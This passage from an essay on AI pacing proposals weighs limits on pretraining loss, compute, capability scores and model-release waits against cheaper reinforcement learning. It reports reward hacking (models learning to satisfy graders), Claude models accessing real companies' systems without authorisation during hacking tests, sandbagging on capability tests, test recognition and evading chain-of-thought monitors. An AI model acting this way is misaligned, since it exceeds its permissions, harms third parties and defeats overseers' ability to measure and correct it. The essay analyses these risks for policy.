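More varied training could favor the habit of satisfying graders over narrower tricks, even with the same amount of compute. Suppose a run divides 10,000 rollouts equally among 10 environments. A trick that works in only one environment can earn rewards in 1,000 rollouts. With 1,000 environments, the same trick can earn rewards in only 10 rollouts. But the habit of working out what the grader checks and satisfying it can earn rewards in all 10,000 rollouts either way.

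A limit on pretraining could therefore lead laboratories that depend on RL to seek many more kinds of task, because scores level off when they train repeatedly on the same ones. Cheaper RL would make the extra tasks affordable. This variety could spread bad habits, but it should also help to spread good ones if graders consistently reward a model for checking its work and staying within its instructions. The overall effect depends largely on how many of the environments reward the wrong behavior.

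#### Flawed training tasks

Kaplan's other evidence is Anthropic's finding that flawed RL environments contributed to recent incidents. For instance, an environment might reward a model for finding a password without checking whether the model had permission to search the computer where it found it. A model trained on many such tasks could learn to disregard permissions.

Kaplan was probably referring to the incidents in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In four tests of hacking ability, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems. The evaluation partner that built the tests had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but misconfigured software gave it a real connection. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet and found three of the four incidents,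 or about one per 47,000 transcripts. It later searched 481 million transcripts, including some from RL, and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two faults in the models' behavior: reasoning their way to conclusions that suited them, and being willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. A reward for finishing the task could easily encourage the second fault. Still, a misconfiguration was enough to turn a simulated attack into a real one, and Anthropic calls flawed environments one contributing cause among several. This evidence supports better checks on training tasks more clearly than less RL.

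#### The evidence on the other side

Laboratories also use RL to teach models to behave well, as Kaplan acknowledges, so it is not only a source of danger. On OpenAI's test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target, misbehavior fell from 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for GPT-6 Astra, even though the later model was more capable. Some misbehavior may only have become harder to see, however, because models increasingly recognize tests.

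Better pretraining also has risks. Pachocki expects that as pretraining loss falls further, today's main methods of checking a model's intentions will work less well, and models will get better at recognizing when they are being tested or trained. One of those methods is reading the chain of thought. A model with better pretraining may need less written reasoning to reach the same answer, which leaves a monitor less to read. In this respect, an ability that comes from RL and long answers could be easier to monitor than the same ability from pretraining.

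Existing evidence shows that RL changes a model's behavior for better or worse, depending on what the tasks reward, but not that capability gained through RL is more dangerous than an equal gain from pretraining. To settle that question, researchers would need to compare two equally capable models, one that owed more to pretraining and one that owed more to RL, and measure how often each deceived its users or evaded its monitors. No laboratory appears to have published such a comparison.

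### What happens when a limit ends

Under a limit on loss, companies would still have reasons to look for better pretraining methods, even if they could not yet use them to train a better model. Larsen and colleagues warn that this creates an overhang, a store of unused methods that allows a sudden jump in progress later. If the companies relaxed the limit, or one of them broke it, models could quickly catch up to near the original trend. Someone could also leak or steal the unused methods.

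Suppose a laboratory's models gain one point a month on a capability index, half from pretraining and half from RL, and a dangerous ability appears 10 points above today's level. Without a limit, the ability appears after 10 months. Now suppose a 12-month limit stops the gains from pretraining while RL and research continue.

RL adds 6 points in that year. If the laboratory then uses all its stored discoveries at once, its next model jumps another 6 points and passes the dangerous level. Leaving aside the time needed to train that model, the limit has delayed the ability by only two months. It has also removed the intermediate models that researchers could have studied. If the limit instead rises slowly, so that models gain one point a month again, they reach the dangerous level after 16 months, a delay of six months. The way a limit ends can therefore matter more than how long it lasts.

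In the same example, RL alone would have to add a full point a month to defeat the limit. The dangerous ability would then appear after 10 months, as it would have without a limit. A single saving could not double RL's pace to that level, because doubling it would require squaring the yearly growth in effective RL compute, for example from tenfold to a hundredfold.

A limit on all progress would create a larger overhang of stored progress. In the example, freezing both stages while research continued at full speed would leave a jump of 12 points instead of 6. Larsen and colleagues make this point in favor of Pachocki's proposal, which creates somewhat less overhang because it allows training after pretraining to continue. They also argue that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the extra time gained at the start. Some safety research takes calendar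 time however many people work on it, and companies might never release the stored progress all at once.

They conclude that a limit on loss would help, though less than other proposals. They think its gaps are a reason to add to it, since a first shared standard would be easier to extend than to create. They would support it much more strongly if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods. They also note that Pachocki does not say who would decide whether a company has complied.

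### How cheaper RL affects each kind of limit

Loss is one of several things a limit could cover. The figures below are rough estimates of how much of the earlier pace would remain if companies complied. They are based on Ivanov's results for open models and the earlier example in which effective compute grows 24-fold a year.

| Limit | Pace that remains | Effect of cheaper RL |
|---|---|---|
| No model with a lower pretraining loss | about half | raises the remaining pace |
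| No growth in compute for capability work | about 56% | raises the remaining pace |
| No model above a set capability score | full pace below the score, none above it | models reach the score sooner |
| 14-day wait before a model helps to build others | about 98% | none on the wait itself |

#### Loss

Cheaper RL weakens a limit on loss more directly than any other limit, because RL's gains do not appear in the measured loss. The proposal also makes a mistake that Caputo identified in earlier laws by assuming that larger pretraining runs will remain the main way to improve models. A limit on loss still has an advantage over a limit on pretraining compute. A more efficient pretraining method lets a company build a stronger model with the same compute, but measuring the model would reveal its lower loss.

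#### Compute for capability work

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to restrict all the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. The restriction would cover chips used for RL as well as pretraining, so a company would gain nothing by moving chips from one to the other.

Deciding what counts as capability work is difficult. Westover and Sheffield want a definition that still works when companies rename their activities to avoid it, and that experts can apply without much disagreement. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but they prefer to exclude some safety work and product development, so that companies can use the remaining chips to make models safer and people outside the companies can still use the models. When in doubt, they would rather count harmless work as capability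 work than miss work that speeds up progress.

This definition is hard to apply to RL, because a single run can teach a model both to write better code and to refuse dangerous requests. A company might also describe RL on programming tasks as product development. Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping the exceptions if they prove too hard to judge, but then the limit would hold back safety training too.

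Efficiency gains also erode a limit on compute. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a company that has to halve its compute gets back to its old effective compute in less than five months. To stop effective compute from growing, regulators would have to cut the permitted compute by a factor of six every year. In practice the erosion would probably be slower, since researchers need chips to find and test efficiency gains, and the limit would cover those chips too. The main advantage of a compute limit over a limit on loss is that it slows the search for more efficient RL, which a limit on loss encourages.

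Enforcing the limit would require detailed figures on how each company uses its chips. Anthropic has proposed publishing such figures and intends to let evaluators from several organizations check them. Unused chips would create an overhang of their own, because a company could switch them back to capability work as soon as the limit ended.

#### Measured capability

A limit on the scores of finished models counts everything RL adds, so a developer cannot get around it by training more cheaply. Kaplan proposes tracking not only loss but also the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Under his approach, o3 would have come closer to a limit than GPT-4.5.

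The main weakness of a capability limit is that capabilities are hard to measure. Kinniment and colleagues found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Even on an ordinary index, the uncertainty range for GPT-5.2 runs from 149 to 157, so nobody could say with confidence whether it had crossed a limit of 153. A company could also train a model to do badly on the tests and restore its abilities afterwards with a little more RL.

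A capability test also comes late, because it can only be run once the model exists. By then a company may already be using the model, or someone may have stolen it. Cheaper RL makes this worse, since a company can take a model that passed and train it past the limit within days. Evaluators would have to set the limit low enough to leave a margin, and repeat the tests whenever training resumed.

#### Waiting periods and release dates

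Cheaper RL can't shorten a 14-day wait, which guarantees some time for testing but slows progress very little. Suppose a new model would make Anthropic's research 1.25 times as fast. During the wait, researchers do 14 days' work instead of 17.5. Once they can use the model, they make up the difference in about three days. Over a 180-day cycle, that is a delay of less than 2%. The wait would have to be much longer to slow progress substantially, which may be why Amodei says it could grow.

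The rule also needs to define what counts as a new model. In the earlier example of a laboratory that makes RL four times faster, a 54-day RL stage takes 13.5 days. That laboratory could put a model through another full RL stage during the two-week wait, then use a version that evaluators had not tested. If a company trained its model continuously, it would be unclear when the wait should begin.

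Delaying the public release is an even weaker measure, because the company can use the model internally in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues point out that this builds up an overhang of finished but unreleased capabilities. Progress looks slower to outsiders while the company's own research continues at full speed.

No single limit deals with all of these problems. Restricting compute for capability work and regularly testing capabilities would be the hardest combination for cheaper RL to defeat, because the restriction would slow the search for savings and the tests would catch the gains from any savings researchers still find. A limit on loss could add a warning before the RL stage begins. But each addition requires more access for evaluators and more judgment about unclear cases.

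### Objections to slowing down at all

Amodei opposes a general pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states could then build powerful AI first. This is a practical concern because the American lead is small. In early December 2026, the best Chinese open model was 93 days behind the best public closed models. If American companies stopped for three months and Chinese developers kept up their pace, most of that lead would disappear. Anthropic's six-week delay equals almost half of it, though its rivals could maintain the American lead while Anthropic waits.

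The comparison exaggerates the danger somewhat. Some open developers train their models to imitate closed ones, so they would also slow down if the leading closed developers produced nothing new to imitate. Amodei also wants to keep chip export controls while the United States seeks cooperation with China. Cheaper RL weakens those controls because it lets developers with few chips do more, starting from existing open pretrained models.

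Enforcement is also difficult among willing companies. Each would suspect the others of secretly doing extra RL, which can't be detected from a published loss. Outside evaluators working within each company could reduce this suspicion if the company could not choose what they see. Amodei acknowledges that some useful agreements between competitors are legally difficult and would need government support.

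Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to the people making the proposals. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. He asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. A leading company has an obvious interest in rules that preserve its lead. The rules may still be sound, but that interest is a good reason to have governments write them.

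The choice of measure can favor one company over another in the same way. While OpenAI's pretraining is improving fast, a limit on loss would constrain it more than a rival that relied more on RL. OpenAI proposed the limit anyway, and Pachocki admits that publishing the figures helped its competitors, which is some evidence of good faith.

Slowing down also delays the benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. A delay of even six months would cost many lives if he is right about the benefits, but it might prevent a catastrophe if he is right about the risks. Limiting only the building of stronger models would resolve part of this conflict, because people could still use existing ones, as Westover and Sheffield intend with their exceptions. Medical researchers could keep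 using the models they have, but they would have to wait for any treatment that only a stronger model could find.
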